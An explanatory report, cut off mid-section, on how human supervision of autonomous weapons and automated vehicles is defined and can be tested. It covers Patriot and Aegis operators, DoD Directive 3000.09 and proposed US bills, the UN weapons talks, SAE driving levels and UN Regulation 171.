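# Testing Human Supervision Requirements for Autonomous Weapons and Vehicles

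## What it means for a person to supervise a weapon or a vehicle

Human supervision requirements are rules that require a person to watch over a machine that acts by itself, exercise judgement over what it does, or stand ready to take over from it. The machines covered include weapons that can select and engage targets and road vehicles that can steer and brake by themselves. Someone must then show that the person does what the rule assumes, or judge whether the person did. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) notes that the United States has fielded the Patriot, Aegis and Phalanx defence systems for decades, and that each can engage targets by itself under defined conditions.

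When a driver switches on a driver assistance system on a motorway, the system steers, brakes and accelerates to keep the car in its lane and at a distance from the car ahead. The driver must notice anything the system misses or misreads, such as lane markings that run out, a stationary lorry or a car cutting in, even if no alarm sounds. Under the definition in *Levels of Automation*, a guide from the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (the American carmakers' association), the driver must be ready to take control "with or without warning". The wheel and pedals work throughout, so the driver can override the system by braking a little, swerving or switching it off, until the car can no longer stop or turn in time.

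An operator supervises a battery of Patriot, the US Army's ground-based air and missile defence system, from a console. In automatic mode, the software labels each object the radar detects as friend, unknown or hostile, based on its position, speed, electronic emissions and reply to a radio query known as identification friend or foe. If the object meets the set criteria for a threat, the battery fires unless the operator halts the engagement (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, 2024). The operator has to notice when a label is wrong, which usually requires outside information that the software lacks. The operator can then stop the launch or abort the missile in flight, but Hawley, an engineering psychologist with more than 35 years' experience around the system, complains in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that automatic mode has few "decision leverage points" at which a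 person can influence the engagement logic.

The car and the Patriot missile system both keep operating if the person supervising them does nothing. The driver can make small corrections to what the car is doing, while the Patriot operator has something closer to a veto.

### Supervisory control

Supervising a weapon or vehicle is a form of supervisory control, in which a machine carries out a task while a person sets its goals, monitors it and can intervene. The theory goes back to the engineer Thomas Sheridan's work on a problem in space flight. Signals to a distant spacecraft can take minutes or hours, so a controller on the ground cannot easily steer it in real time. Sheridan proposed dividing control between the people on the ground and the computers on board, as Hawley, Mares and Giammanco recount in *The Human Side of Automation* (2005).

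*Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984), the report of a workshop for the US National Research Council, gives a strict and a broad definition of supervisory control. In the strict sense, one or more people set the starting conditions for a computer, adjust it from time to time and receive information from it, while the computer itself closes the control loop by sensing its surroundings, acting on them and sensing the result. The broad sense also includes a computer that only condenses data for a display, or only turns a command into detailed actions, with no immediate feedback. The definitions differ in how far the computer can act on new information with only a blanket authorisation from the supervisor. The assisted car and the Patriot battery both meet the strict definition. The report's simplest example of supervisory control is a lift operator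 who sees a passenger coming and presses the button that reopens the closing door.

Sheridan divides the supervisor's work into planning, instructing the computer, monitoring it, intervening, and learning from experience. Another of Sheridan's lists, published by the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society (HFES), adds diagnosing the problem between monitoring and intervening. This step is worth including because a supervisor can see that something is wrong without knowing what it is. The supervisor monitors and makes small adjustments continually, gives new instructions after intervening, and applies what was learned to the next plan only after a long interval.

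A motorway driver does nearly all of the supervising alone and within seconds. In a Patriot battery, other people do much of the planning and instructing before any aircraft appears, by setting the engagement criteria and the rules of engagement. The operator at the console mainly monitors and intervenes. Several people may therefore share the supervision, and a test of the console operator covers only part of it.

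Sheridan and Hennessy also say that the supervisor of a complex, semi-autonomous system cannot be aware of everything happening in it, and may be unable to weigh all the relevant factors even with all the information. Rule-writers tend to forget this limit, but no supervisor can meet a requirement to know everything the machine is doing.

### In, on and out of the loop

Writers on weapons usually classify systems by the person's place in a "loop" of sensing, deciding and acting. With a human in the loop, the machine cannot take the critical action until a person commands or approves it. With a human on the loop, the machine acts by itself while a person watches and can stop or override it. With a human out of the loop, the machine selects and attacks targets and nobody can stop it.

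A Patriot crew can move between two of these positions by changing mode. In semi-automatic mode the battery will not fire until the operator authorises it, while in automatic mode it fires unless the operator objects. The mode determines what happens when the operator does nothing, but the crew, radar and missiles stay the same.

The difference between a human on the loop and one out of the loop can depend on how much time the person has to intervene. Hawley and colleagues reproduce Sheridan's ten-level scale of automation, on which the computer at level 5 carries out its suggestion if the operator approves, at level 6 allows a restricted time for a veto, and at level 7 acts and then informs the operator. If the veto time at level 6 is short enough, the operator is in practice at level 7. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020) illustrates the same problem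 with two imaginary weapons. People frame the initial selection of targets for both. After that, nobody can override Weapon A, while a person can override Weapon B but has very little time to do so. Weapon B has a human on the loop by definition, but Firlej and Taeihagh leave open whether a person controls it, because that depends on the conditions in which someone could use the veto.

Having a person in the loop does not guarantee judgement either. A US delegation to international talks on autonomous weapons, quoted by Firlej and Taeihagh, argued that an operator who reflexively presses a button to approve recommended strikes exercises little or no judgement. Something similar happened in some of the Patriot friendly-fire incidents of 2003, when, according to Kahn and colleagues, an operator in semi-automatic mode confirmed an engagement against a wrongly identified track.

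### The levels of driving automation

Road vehicles have their own scale of automation, which SAE International, an engineering standards body, first issued in 2014 and last revised as *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). According to Smith's *Controlling Humans and Machines* (2016), its drafters deliberately avoided the word "control" because engineers associate it with sensors and actuators, lawyers with a grant of authority, and the public with runaway cars. They instead wrote down who does what. The table follows the wording of SAE International's *SAE J3016 Visual Chart* (2021) and adds that a Level 3 driver may look away from the road.

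| Level | What the feature does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gives warnings and momentary assistance | Drives |
| 1 | Steers, or brakes and accelerates | Drives, and supervises constantly |
| 2 | Steers, brakes and accelerates | Drives, and supervises constantly |
| 3 | Drives under limited conditions | Need not watch the road, but must drive when the feature requests it |
| 4 | Drives under limited conditions | Rides, and never has to take over |
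| 5 | Drives under all conditions | Rides, and never has to take over |

For supervision, the key distinction is between Levels 2 and 3. A driver assistance system (Level 2) steers, brakes and accelerates, but the person remains the driver. PAVE's *Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a public education handout, says this is true even when the person's feet are off the pedals and they are not steering. An automated driving system (Levels 3 to 5) performs the whole driving task, though at Levels 3 and 4 it does so only within its operational design domain, which is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions it was designed for. As *Driving Automation Definitions* puts it, "If you're expected to pay attention, you're still driving". The levels apply to features, not whole vehicles, so one car can have a Level 2 feature for one kind of road and a Level 3 feature for another.

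At Level 3 of driving automation, the person is a fallback user, who may look away from the road but must respond when the system issues a request to take over. A test should measure whether the person responds in time and then drives safely. It should not measure whether the person watches the traffic before the request, because Level 3 does not require that.

Specialists also blur this line. Firlej and Taeihagh write that most vehicles equipped with automated driving systems are at Level 2, which is a contradiction in SAE's terms. *Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a "conditionally automated" car whose driver must supervise it constantly. *Levels of Automation*, a guide from the US road safety regulator NHTSA, uses "conditional automation" for Level 3, but constant supervision is the Level 2 duty. Anyone reading a requirement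 or a test report should therefore check what the person must do and disregard labels such as "conditionally automated".

### Direct control and control by design

Firlej and Taeihagh offer a scheme that separates direct control from indirect control. It covers weapons, which SAE's scale does not, and the decisions people make before a machine is used, which terms like "in the loop" and "on the loop" leave out. They built it from US defence and transport documents from 2012 to 2018, partly to avoid the argument over what "autonomy" means.

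Direct control means that a person can act on the system while it operates, either in the loop or on it. The authors list remote control as a further type, but they also say it can be in the loop or on the loop, depending on the technical arrangement. The term describes where the person is more than how much the person controls. A pilot flying a drone by radio is in the loop at a distance. Remote assistance for driverless cars fits less well, because the distant person gives advice or approval while the vehicle keeps performing the driving task, and that person may be unable to override it.

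Under indirect control, or control by design, people set a system's limits, verify and validate its software, review its legality and approve it for a stated use before it operates. Firlej and Taeihagh add an "ethical code", by which developers would decide in advance how a vehicle behaves when a crash is unavoidable, but they concede that regulators have hardly developed it. Calling this human control is a stretch, since no person operates the system or intervenes. Still, it makes explicit that if designers don't make certain choices about harm, nobody will.

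By this scheme the motorway driver is on the loop, because the system works the controls and the person intervenes. SAE nevertheless counts the same person as driving, and Firlej and Taeihagh give ordinary driving as their example of a human in the loop. The conflict is smaller than it seems, since Firlej and Taeihagh's typology classifies by who operates the system at a given moment, while SAE's levels classify by how the person and the system divide the driving task. A driver can therefore let the system work the controls and still be driving by SAE's definition.

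The Patriot operator in automatic mode is also on the loop, but has so few points of influence that most of the control lies in the design. Americans for Responsible Innovation argue more generally that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once a system is in the field. Patriot's history supports this. Its engineers adapted the automatic engagement logic from Safeguard, an anti-missile system for nuclear war at the edge of space, where tolerance of risk was very high. Patriot works in lower and more cluttered air, where, as Hawley explains, objects are considerably more likely to be misidentified. Operators were expected to compensate for this higher risk, with only a few seconds to press a stop button.

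### Autonomy function by function

A weapon can be autonomous in some functions and not in others. Firlej and Taeihagh distinguish at least four functions: trigger, targeting, navigation and mobility. Precision-guided munitions move and trigger by themselves, and some also navigate by themselves, but a person picks the target. The Samsung SGR-1 sentry gun finds targets by itself using motion detectors, but its movement, navigation and trigger are not autonomous.

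The functions can be automated separately because they pose different problems. Reaching a known position has a measurable error. Deciding whether a blip is a hostile aircraft means resolving ambiguity, often with information from outside the machine. Hawley found Patriot's algorithms "brittle" at this task, meaning unreliable in unusual or unclear situations. Target engagement can also be automated in part. Kahn and colleagues report that crews using the Navy's Aegis system can turn on parts of automatic identification and keep the decision to fire for themselves. Similarly, a Level 2 car automates steering and speed but leaves the driver to monitor the road.

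Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues reject any single ordered scale of autonomy, partly because it disregards such differences in function. A tester therefore cannot check the claim that "a human supervises the system" unless it specifies which function the human supervises.

### Present, able, effective

None of these classifications shows whether supervision works. Firlej and Taeihagh studied how US agencies understand human control, not whether any measure succeeds. A rule can require that a person be present, that the person be able to intervene, or that the person be effective when intervening. Each requirement needs its own evidence, because a person who is present may be unable to intervene, and a person who can intervene may do so ineffectively.

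A seat sensor or a duty roster can easily show that a person is present, but presence alone is worth little. US air defence units have long worked under a requirement for "positive human control". By Hawley's account, nobody ever clearly defined this requirement, and officials confidently declared it met with little more than a "warm body" at the console.

Showing that a person is able to intervene takes more proof. The override has to work, and the person needs the information and authority to use it. The time budget, which runs from the first sign of trouble to the last moment when intervention can help, has to be longer than the time the person needs. Engineers can establish much of this without anyone ever intervening, so it is weaker evidence that a person will intervene in practice. Smith, discussing the road traffic treaties, distinguishes a driver's ability to control a vehicle from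 the exercise of that control.

Supervision is effective when the person notices the problem, judges it correctly and acts in time. In the first fatal US crash involving Tesla's Autopilot, in 2016, the Level 2 system failed to distinguish a white trailer from a bright sky. The driver was in the seat, which would have satisfied a check for presence, but Kahn and colleagues write that the driver had ignored multiple alerts to keep hands on the wheel.

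Effective supervision also means leaving the machine alone when it is right. In 1988, the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing nearly 300 people. The ship's Aegis system had correctly identified a climbing civilian aircraft, but the crew, under extreme stress, reported a descending military one. The number of interventions would therefore be a poor measure of how well a person supervises.

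Supervision rules affect who is blamed for an accident as well as safety. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues argue that a person's responsibility should be in proportion to their ability and authority to control the system. If a rule only requires someone to be present, that person can be held responsible for an accident that nobody in their position could have prevented.

A supervisor can keep formal authority over a system while losing practical control of it. National Defense University's *Losing the Loop* includes a table of rising autonomy that pairs supervisory autonomy with a human role of "oversight and intervention authority" and a "reduced depth of engagement". Known human limits explain this pairing. Research cited by Hawley and colleagues found that even highly motivated operators struggle to watch a display for more than about half an hour when little happens on it. Automation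 bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other available evidence shows it to be wrong, leads people both to follow bad instructions and to miss hazards that set off no alarm. Supervisors who seldom do the task by hand also lose skill, so they are out of practice when they have to take over.

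## Finding what weapons rules require of the human

The main US rule on supervising weapons is Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. Ashton Carter, then Deputy Secretary of Defense, issued the first version in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, and the current version took effect on 25 January 2023. The directive is internal policy, so the department can rewrite it without asking Congress. Michael Horowitz, the official who briefed reporters on the 2023 version, said it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system". According to the trade news site Breaking Defense, he added that it does not cover the science and technology phase, which includes laboratory work and field experiments.

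### Which weapons the directive covers

The directive defines an autonomous weapon system as one that can select and engage targets after activation without further intervention by an operator. Some are "operator-supervised", meaning an operator can end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific group, but a model of tank does not. A munition sent to hit a tank column that an operator has selected is therefore semi-autonomous, while one sent to hit any tank of a given model in a valley is autonomous.

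A weapon's classification depends a lot on how its crew intends to use it. Homing missiles that lock on after launch count as semi-autonomous if the crew's procedures make it as likely as possible that the seeker will find only the chosen targets when it switches on. Two identical missiles can therefore fall into different categories, so an examiner cannot classify a weapon by inspecting the hardware. Tan (2026) complains in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that nobody can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

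Software that only recommends targets may fall outside the directive, which covers only weapon systems. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* describes general-purpose models such as Claude and ChatGPT helping troops identify likely targets in the war in Iran. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues for treating the whole "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system. Without a change like this, the main US rule on human judgement could fail to cover an analyst who approves a machine's list of targets.

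### The directive clause by clause

In the table, a clause is testable if two reviewers with the same evidence would have to reach the same answer. It is partly testable if it names something a reviewer can check but does not set the standard it must meet, and undefined if it gives neither something to check nor a standard.

| Paragraph | Duty | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2.a | Design the weapon to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" | Undefined |
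| 1.2.a(1)(b) | Complete engagements within the time and area that commanders and operators intend | Partly testable |
| 1.2.a(1)(b) | If that is impossible, end the engagement or get operator input before continuing | Testable |
| 1.2.a(1)(c) | Minimise the probability and consequences of failures | Partly testable |
| 1.2.a(3) | Give trained operators an understandable interface, status feedback and clear procedures for switching functions on and off | Partly testable |
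| 1.2.b | Use the weapon with appropriate care and within the law of war and rules of engagement | Partly testable |
| 2.9.b(7) and (8) | Certify that operators have the training to exercise appropriate judgement, and review that training periodically | Partly testable |
| Section 3 | Verify, validate and test the weapon under realistic conditions, and again after changes | Partly testable |
| 1.2.c and 4.1 | Get approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding | Testable |
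| 1.2.d | Skip the senior review for four kinds of use | Partly testable |
| 4.2 | Waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need | Partly testable |

The judgement clause requires designers to build a weapon that *allows* people to exercise judgement, but leaves open whether they do. Reviewers must later verify that the equipment, doctrine and training "have been demonstrated to allow" appropriate judgement, but the directive doesn't specify what that demonstration must show. The judgement may also come from a commander who planned the mission hours earlier.

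A Defense Department official told NOTUS that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities". The directive's wording does not support this. The directive defines autonomous weapons as weapons that can engage targets without further operator input, and explains how officials can approve them.

The clause on time and area becomes testable once someone writes down what the commander intended. Suppose a commander sends a munition to search a square of ground for thirty minutes. Testers can check whether it attacks outside the square or after the thirty minutes. If nobody records those limits beforehand, people can later claim that almost any engagement was consistent with the commander's intent.

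The fallback is the directive's clearest duty concerning the operator. If the weapon cannot keep to those limits, it must end the engagement or get more input from the operator, so the operator's silence cannot count as permission to continue. A tester can cut the radio link, let the time run out and see whether the weapon stops. The fallback works only if the weapon detects that it can't keep to the limits. A weapon that has miscalculated its position may carry on in the wrong place, so the test has to include that case.

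For the interface, a reviewer can check that the display shows which actions the operator performs and which the system performs, that it reports the system's status, and that there is a procedure for switching functions off. The directive sets no threshold for "readily understandable", no limit on how many weapons one operator may supervise, and no minimum time for an override. Its closest equivalent to a time limit is in the definition of an operator-supervised weapon, which requires that the operator be able to stop the weapon before damage becomes unacceptable. A tester can measure how long an operator takes to stop an engagement, but someone else has to decide how much damage is acceptable.

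The training duty has a similar gap. It is clear whether a signed certificate exists, but the certificate certifies that operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment", and that phrase is vague.

The glossary is more useful on failures than the clause itself. It counts human error and faulty human-machine interaction as failures, along with jamming, coding errors and enemy decoys. A programme office therefore can't discard a bad test result on the grounds that the operator pressed the wrong button. But the glossary defines minimising failure as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", without giving a number.

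Section 3 calls for "rigorous" verification and validation and "realistic" testing, including analysis of unexpected behaviour and further testing when a software change gives the weapon a new operating state. A reviewer can confirm that tests took place but cannot tell from the directive how good the results had to be. Under the directive, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering oversees the writing of "concrete, testable requirements" for the parts of a weapon that do not use AI, and the setting of minimum thresholds of risk and reliability. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation oversees standards for realistic operational testing. Someone checking a particular weapon would need those documents, which should contain the thresholds for passing that the directive lacks.

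### Senior review, exemptions and the waiver

The Under Secretaries for Policy and for Research and Engineering and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve an autonomous weapon before formal development. They check designs and plans, including whether the design accounts for risks to people and things that are not targets. The weapon needs a second approval before fielding, when the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment replaces the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering. The reviewers then check what the programme has built and demonstrated, and whether a monitoring regime is in place. Putting a prototype into operational use counts as fielding, so a programme cannot avoid this review by calling its weapon a prototype. The 2023 version of the directive also created a working group, which Scharre (2023) notes in an annotated copy advises parts of the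 department on whether a weapon needs approval.

Four kinds of weapon do not need the senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend installations or crewed platforms against time-critical or saturation attacks, and only engage materiel targets (objects, not people);
- operator-supervised weapons that defend remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles and vessels, also against materiel targets;
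- weapons that apply non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, to materiel targets.

These exemptions remove only the senior review. The judgement, interface, training and testing duties still apply. The exemption for defending installations and crewed platforms describes systems much like Patriot, Aegis and Phalanx, and the best-known failures of weapon supervision happened with the first two. An attack by many missiles leaves no time to ask for confirmation of each shot, which justifies the exemption. But the same shortage of time also makes supervision hardest, so the operators of these weapons most need testing.

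An auditor can still check how a programme uses an exemption. The directive calls for guidance under which officials document, before development and again before fielding, that a weapon qualifies for an exemption. Commanders need specific approval to use or modify an exempt weapon in a way that takes it outside the exemption.

In cases of urgent military need, any of the four senior officials may ask the Deputy Secretary of Defense to waive the review. The directive doesn't define "urgent", put a time limit on the waiver, or require the review to take place later. A separate paragraph on the military departments' responsibilities requires legal reviews, and the waiver provision does not mention that paragraph.

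Outsiders can rarely tell how these rules work in practice. The department "has been largely unforthcoming" about how it applies the directive to specific weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). A section of the fiscal 2025 defence act, U.S. Congress' *Reports on approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapon systems*, requires the Secretary of Defense to report to Congress on the subject every year, with the first report due by the end of 2025.

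### Judgement, control and the word "appropriate"

The United States has for years defended the term "judgment" over "control" in papers for the UN talks on autonomous weapons. It argues that a person can have one without the other. An operator who reflexively approves strikes has control but exercises little judgment. By the same reasoning, a pilot who identifies a warship and fires a homing missile at it has exercised judgment about the use of force, although nobody steers the missile afterwards.

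The argument gives a tester good reason to distrust a record of button presses, because an approval after a two-second glance looks the same in the record as one after careful thought. But it does not show that judgement is enough, since an operator may rightly decide that an attack should stop and have no way to stop it. The directive partly accounts for this by requiring ways to end engagements and deactivate functions.

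In a review of the 2023 directive, Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic made the more basic objection that the department has never explained what level of judgement is "appropriate". They prefer "meaningful human control", partly because control covers carrying out a decision as well as making it. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) likewise reports that the standard "has lacked a clear definition".

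The US replied in a 2018 white paper that "appropriate" has to be flexible because no fixed level of judgement suits every weapon, every kind of warfare or even every function within a weapon. The level does have to vary, since a ship's crew with seconds to stop a missile cannot deliberate as long as officers planning a strike on a building. But each programme could still state what level of judgement its own weapon needs, who exercises it and when, and then show in tests that people manage it. No clause in the directive plainly requires this, and without such a statement no test could disprove a claim that a weapon allows appropriate judgement.

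Britain and NATO also use the word "appropriate". The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, lists the US wording alongside Britain's "appropriate human oversight" and NATO's "appropriate levels of judgment and care". Britain's wider doctrine refers to "meaningful human control", but says this is achieved through "context-appropriate human involvement".

### What the Senate committee proposed

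In June 2026, the Senate Armed Services Committee tried to give the phrase more content in its draft of the annual defence bill for fiscal 2027. The committee approved the bill by 18 votes to 9, according to Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act (S. 4784)* (2026). As the Arms Control Association describes the draft, a weapon would have to:

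- allow human operators to supervise it;
- include methods for intervening or terminating;
- include fail-safe mechanisms that enable manual control;
- give its controllers adequate monitoring data;
- keep records of the data and logic behind its selection of targets.

The draft would also write the directive's review process into law, set criteria for verification and testing, and create a repository for incidents, including failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.

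Several of these duties are easier to test than anything in the judgement clause. Testers can check whether a weapon records why it selected a target, and they can try the termination method. "Adequate" monitoring data, however, is as vague a standard as "appropriate" judgement. NOTUS fairly observes that the bill does not detail what human judgement would look like, since these duties describe features of the machine and do not specify what the person must do. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation would have to ensure that weapons work as anticipated, but the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

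The committee's language largely follows the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, a bill that Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed introduced in the U.S. Senate on 8 June. The bill would require personnel to "consistently monitor" deployed AI-enabled autonomous weapons, which is closer to a duty on the supervisor than anything in the directive's judgement clause. It would also make each approval expire after three years.

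However, its attempt to define "appropriate levels of human judgment" is odd because the two levels it sets are levels of danger. At Level 1, the weapon poses little or no risk to human life or safety if it fails, and at Level 2 it poses moderate to high risk. A programme office could use these levels to identify which weapons need more judgement, but they don't describe what a person must do at either level.

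The exemptions in the Coons-Reed bill also go further than those in the directive. The bill would exempt operator-supervised weapons that intercept time-critical or saturation attacks from its judgement and monitoring duties as well as its review, although a general ban on using lethal force without appropriate human judgement would remain. It would also exempt a weapon that no operator continuously monitors if the Secretary found, after a review, that the weapon was safer and more reliable than supervised alternatives, and notified the congressional defence committees. This exemption would then hold unless one of the committees objected within 30 days.

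The committee also took substantial portions of the U.S. Senate's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act* (2026), a bill by Senator Mark Kelly and Representative Suhas Subramanyam. The bill would require regular assessments of whether operators can identify targets, assess threats and carry out engagements manually, so that they can still work when the autonomous system is unavailable or unreliable. It would also let operators report doubts about a weapon's reliability or its interface without fear of reprisal. Because a person can fail a proficiency assessment, it is a better basis for testing supervision than a certificate of training.

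It is unclear whether Congress has enacted any of this. The House version of the defence bill instead orders updates to the policy on AI and autonomous weapons, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Senate Panel Would Authorize New Four-Star Command for Autonomous Systems*. The latest evidence is indirect and concerns a new command for autonomous systems, which the Senate committee's bill would also authorise. A Pentagon memo of 30 November 2026 on setting up such a command still allowed for the possibility that legislation might not come, according to Vincent (2026) in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. This suggests that the bill was unfinished at that point, and a tester should treat its provisions as proposals until an enacted text shows otherwise.

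The directive is also due for revision. On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed a memorandum that gave the Pentagon 90 days to update it and, according to CSIS, required a review every year after that. In a letter to the Pentagon, Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, doubted that 90 days left enough time for analysis and asked how the new version would prevent friendly fire. Horowitz told NOTUS that he was less worried because he trusts the military to prioritise reliability, but he thought it would be useful for Congress to put the human role into law. Small Wars Journal, an online military journal, reports that Kelly's provision would do so and would effectively override the memorandum by keeping humans in the kill chain. That overstates what the directive now requires, since it does not put a person in every engagement decision.

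The deadline passed in early September, and the January 2023 version still appears to be the latest public one. The department posts current directives on its Directives Division website, so anyone relying on a particular clause should check there first.

### Legal review of new weapons

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires states that have joined it to determine, when they study, develop or acquire a new weapon, whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". The United States has not joined the protocol but reviews its weapons under its own policies. One of these, Directive 3000.09, requires a preliminary legal review before formal development and a completed one before fielding.

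Article 36 doesn't mention operators or supervision, but lawyers review a weapon together with the way its users will normally employ it. They ask, among other things, whether forces can direct the weapon at a particular military objective and whether it causes unnecessary suffering. For an autonomous weapon, the answer to the first question may depend on a person. If the lawyers conclude that the weapon can distinguish soldiers from civilians only because an operator confirms each target, the legal case depends partly on the operator's performance. Evidence that operators approve nearly every target would then undermine the legal review as well as the safety case.

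Lawyers reviewing a weapon under Article 36 do not have to foresee every misuse, and the article doesn't require a state to publish its findings or measure operators' alertness over a long shift. A favourable review therefore shows only that the weapon can be lawful when people use it as planned. The tester should find out which human actions the lawyers assumed and check whether operators perform them under a realistic workload.

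Changes to a weapon can make an old legal review unreliable, especially if software updates alter how the weapon selects targets. The Coons-Reed bill would require an updated review before fielding, but the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering could waive the update, even for longer than a year, during a real-world conflict or for a "compelling national interest". Operators are most likely to use a weapon in ways the original reviewers did not consider under those same conditions.

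### The UN talks

States discuss autonomous weapons mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms and has 128 member states. A Group of Governmental Experts does the drafting, and every decision needs consensus, so any one state can block it.

The experts have tried to combine the rival terms. Their chair's draft of May 2025 called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which joins "judgement", the American word, to "control", the one its critics prefer, and keeps "appropriate". A report the group adopted by consensus in 2023 was more specific about means, listing limits on a weapon's targets and on the duration, area and scale of its operation, along with training for operators. These are close to the testable parts of the US directive, and a tester can see when a weapon breaks a limit on area or duration. In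 September 2025, 42 states told the experts in a joint statement that the draft was ready to be a basis for negotiations. By September 2026 the group had adopted a "heavily watered-down" report, according to *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), which plainly favours a treaty.

The states disagree about whether existing law is enough. According to Jurist, a legal news service, Russia argued that existing law already governs these weapons, and the United States preferred voluntary norms. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a binding protocol. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one.

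Since 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross has also recommended binding rules that would ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people, and restrict the rest. The proposed restrictions include effective human supervision, with timely intervention and deactivation. Testers can at least measure the time budget that "timely" suggests.

The convention's review conference in November 2026 was meant to decide what the experts would do next. A clear majority backed negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. Løvold describes how the proposal shrank during the last two days, first to a "framework protocol" and then to an instrument with binding and non-binding elements. At about two in the morning on 21 November, the text still had states negotiating "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to those words and to "negotiate". An hour and a half later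 the text contained neither, and the states agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

The experts have 2027 and 2028 to draft the instrument, and the states will decide afterwards whether it becomes a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. Jurist reports that the Swiss ambassador who presided over the conference defended the outcome as a "significant step forward", while the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules. For now, anyone testing the supervision of a weapon has to take the standard from national rules and the general law of war.

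## Finding what vehicle rules require of the human

Automated vehicles already have detailed international rules, which autonomous weapons lack. Most come from a UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) forum on vehicle regulations, which works through two treaties. Under the 1958 Agreement, a national authority checks a type of vehicle against a UN Regulation and approves it before sale, and other countries that apply the regulation accept the approval. Under the 1998 Agreement, countries vote on Global Technical Regulations and then start putting them into national law. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that a country that finds it cannot do so must tell the forum why. The United States belongs only to the 1998 Agreement, and American manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

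UN vehicle regulations bind manufacturers, while national traffic law determines what the person must do and who is responsible for a crash, so a tester has to read the two together. The 1968 road traffic convention requires a moving vehicle to have a driver. According to the online glossary *Automated Driving Roles*, a newer article of the convention treats that requirement as met while an automated driving system operates within the rules, but does not declare the system to be a driver. National legislators therefore have to decide who legally takes the driver's place.

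| Person's role | UN rule | Who answers for the driving | What the person must do | What the manufacturer must show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous supervisor | Regulation 171 | The driver | Watch the road and the system throughout, and intervene | The system detects physical signs of disengagement, warns the driver and finally stops the vehicle |
| Fallback user | Regulations 157 and 185 | Depends on national law | Stay available and take over when asked | The system drives safely until the handover and stops safely if nobody responds |
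| Remote supervisor | No detailed UN duties yet | Depends on national law | Advise, approve or drive from a distance | Depends on national law |
| No role in driving | Regulation 185 | Depends on national law | Nothing | The system drives and reaches a safe stop without a fallback user |

### The driver who supervises throughout

UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) covers driver assistance systems and leaves responsibility with the driver, who must "permanently monitor the environment and vehicle/system performance". The driver must be able to override the system at any time with the brakes, accelerator, steering or transmission. The system must check that the driver's hands are on the wheel, that their eyes are on the road, or both. It must warn a driver who seems disengaged and bring the vehicle to a complete stop if the driver ignores the warnings.

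The drafters acknowledge that this monitoring detects physical signs and cannot directly assess "cognitive disengagement". A driver who looks at the road while thinking about something else would pass. The regulation's definition of driver disengagement refers to "the system's determination" that the driver is currently unable to perceive, plan or decide safely, so a driver whose inattention the system misses does not count as disengaged. Testers therefore need a measure of attention that is separate from the system's own log.

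Regulation 171 is more helpful about how strictly to read its duties, which it words in three ways:

- "The system shall" marks a duty that the system must always meet, including in every relevant test.
- "The system shall aim to" marks a duty that the system should generally meet, although circumstances may sometimes prevent it.
- "The system shall be designed to" marks a duty that assessors verify mainly by examining the design, for example its control strategies.

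One failed test is therefore enough to show a breach of a "shall" duty, but not of a "shall aim to" duty, such as the duty to prevent foreseeable misuse by the driver.

The regulation also relies on the driver to make up for the system's shortcomings. When a system starts a manoeuvre, it must be designed to aim to comply with national traffic rules, but the drafters recognise that full compliance may be unachievable because the rules vary so much between countries. The driver's continued involvement "is deemed to compensate for this". A tester would want evidence for this assumption about human performance.

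To get approval, the manufacturer lets auditors review its design documentation, submits the vehicle to tests on tracks and public roads, and monitors the system in service. It must also give drivers information about what the system can and cannot do. The drafters say that neither the regulation nor the approval authority can guarantee that drivers read or understand this material.

### The 2026 extension to hands-off driving

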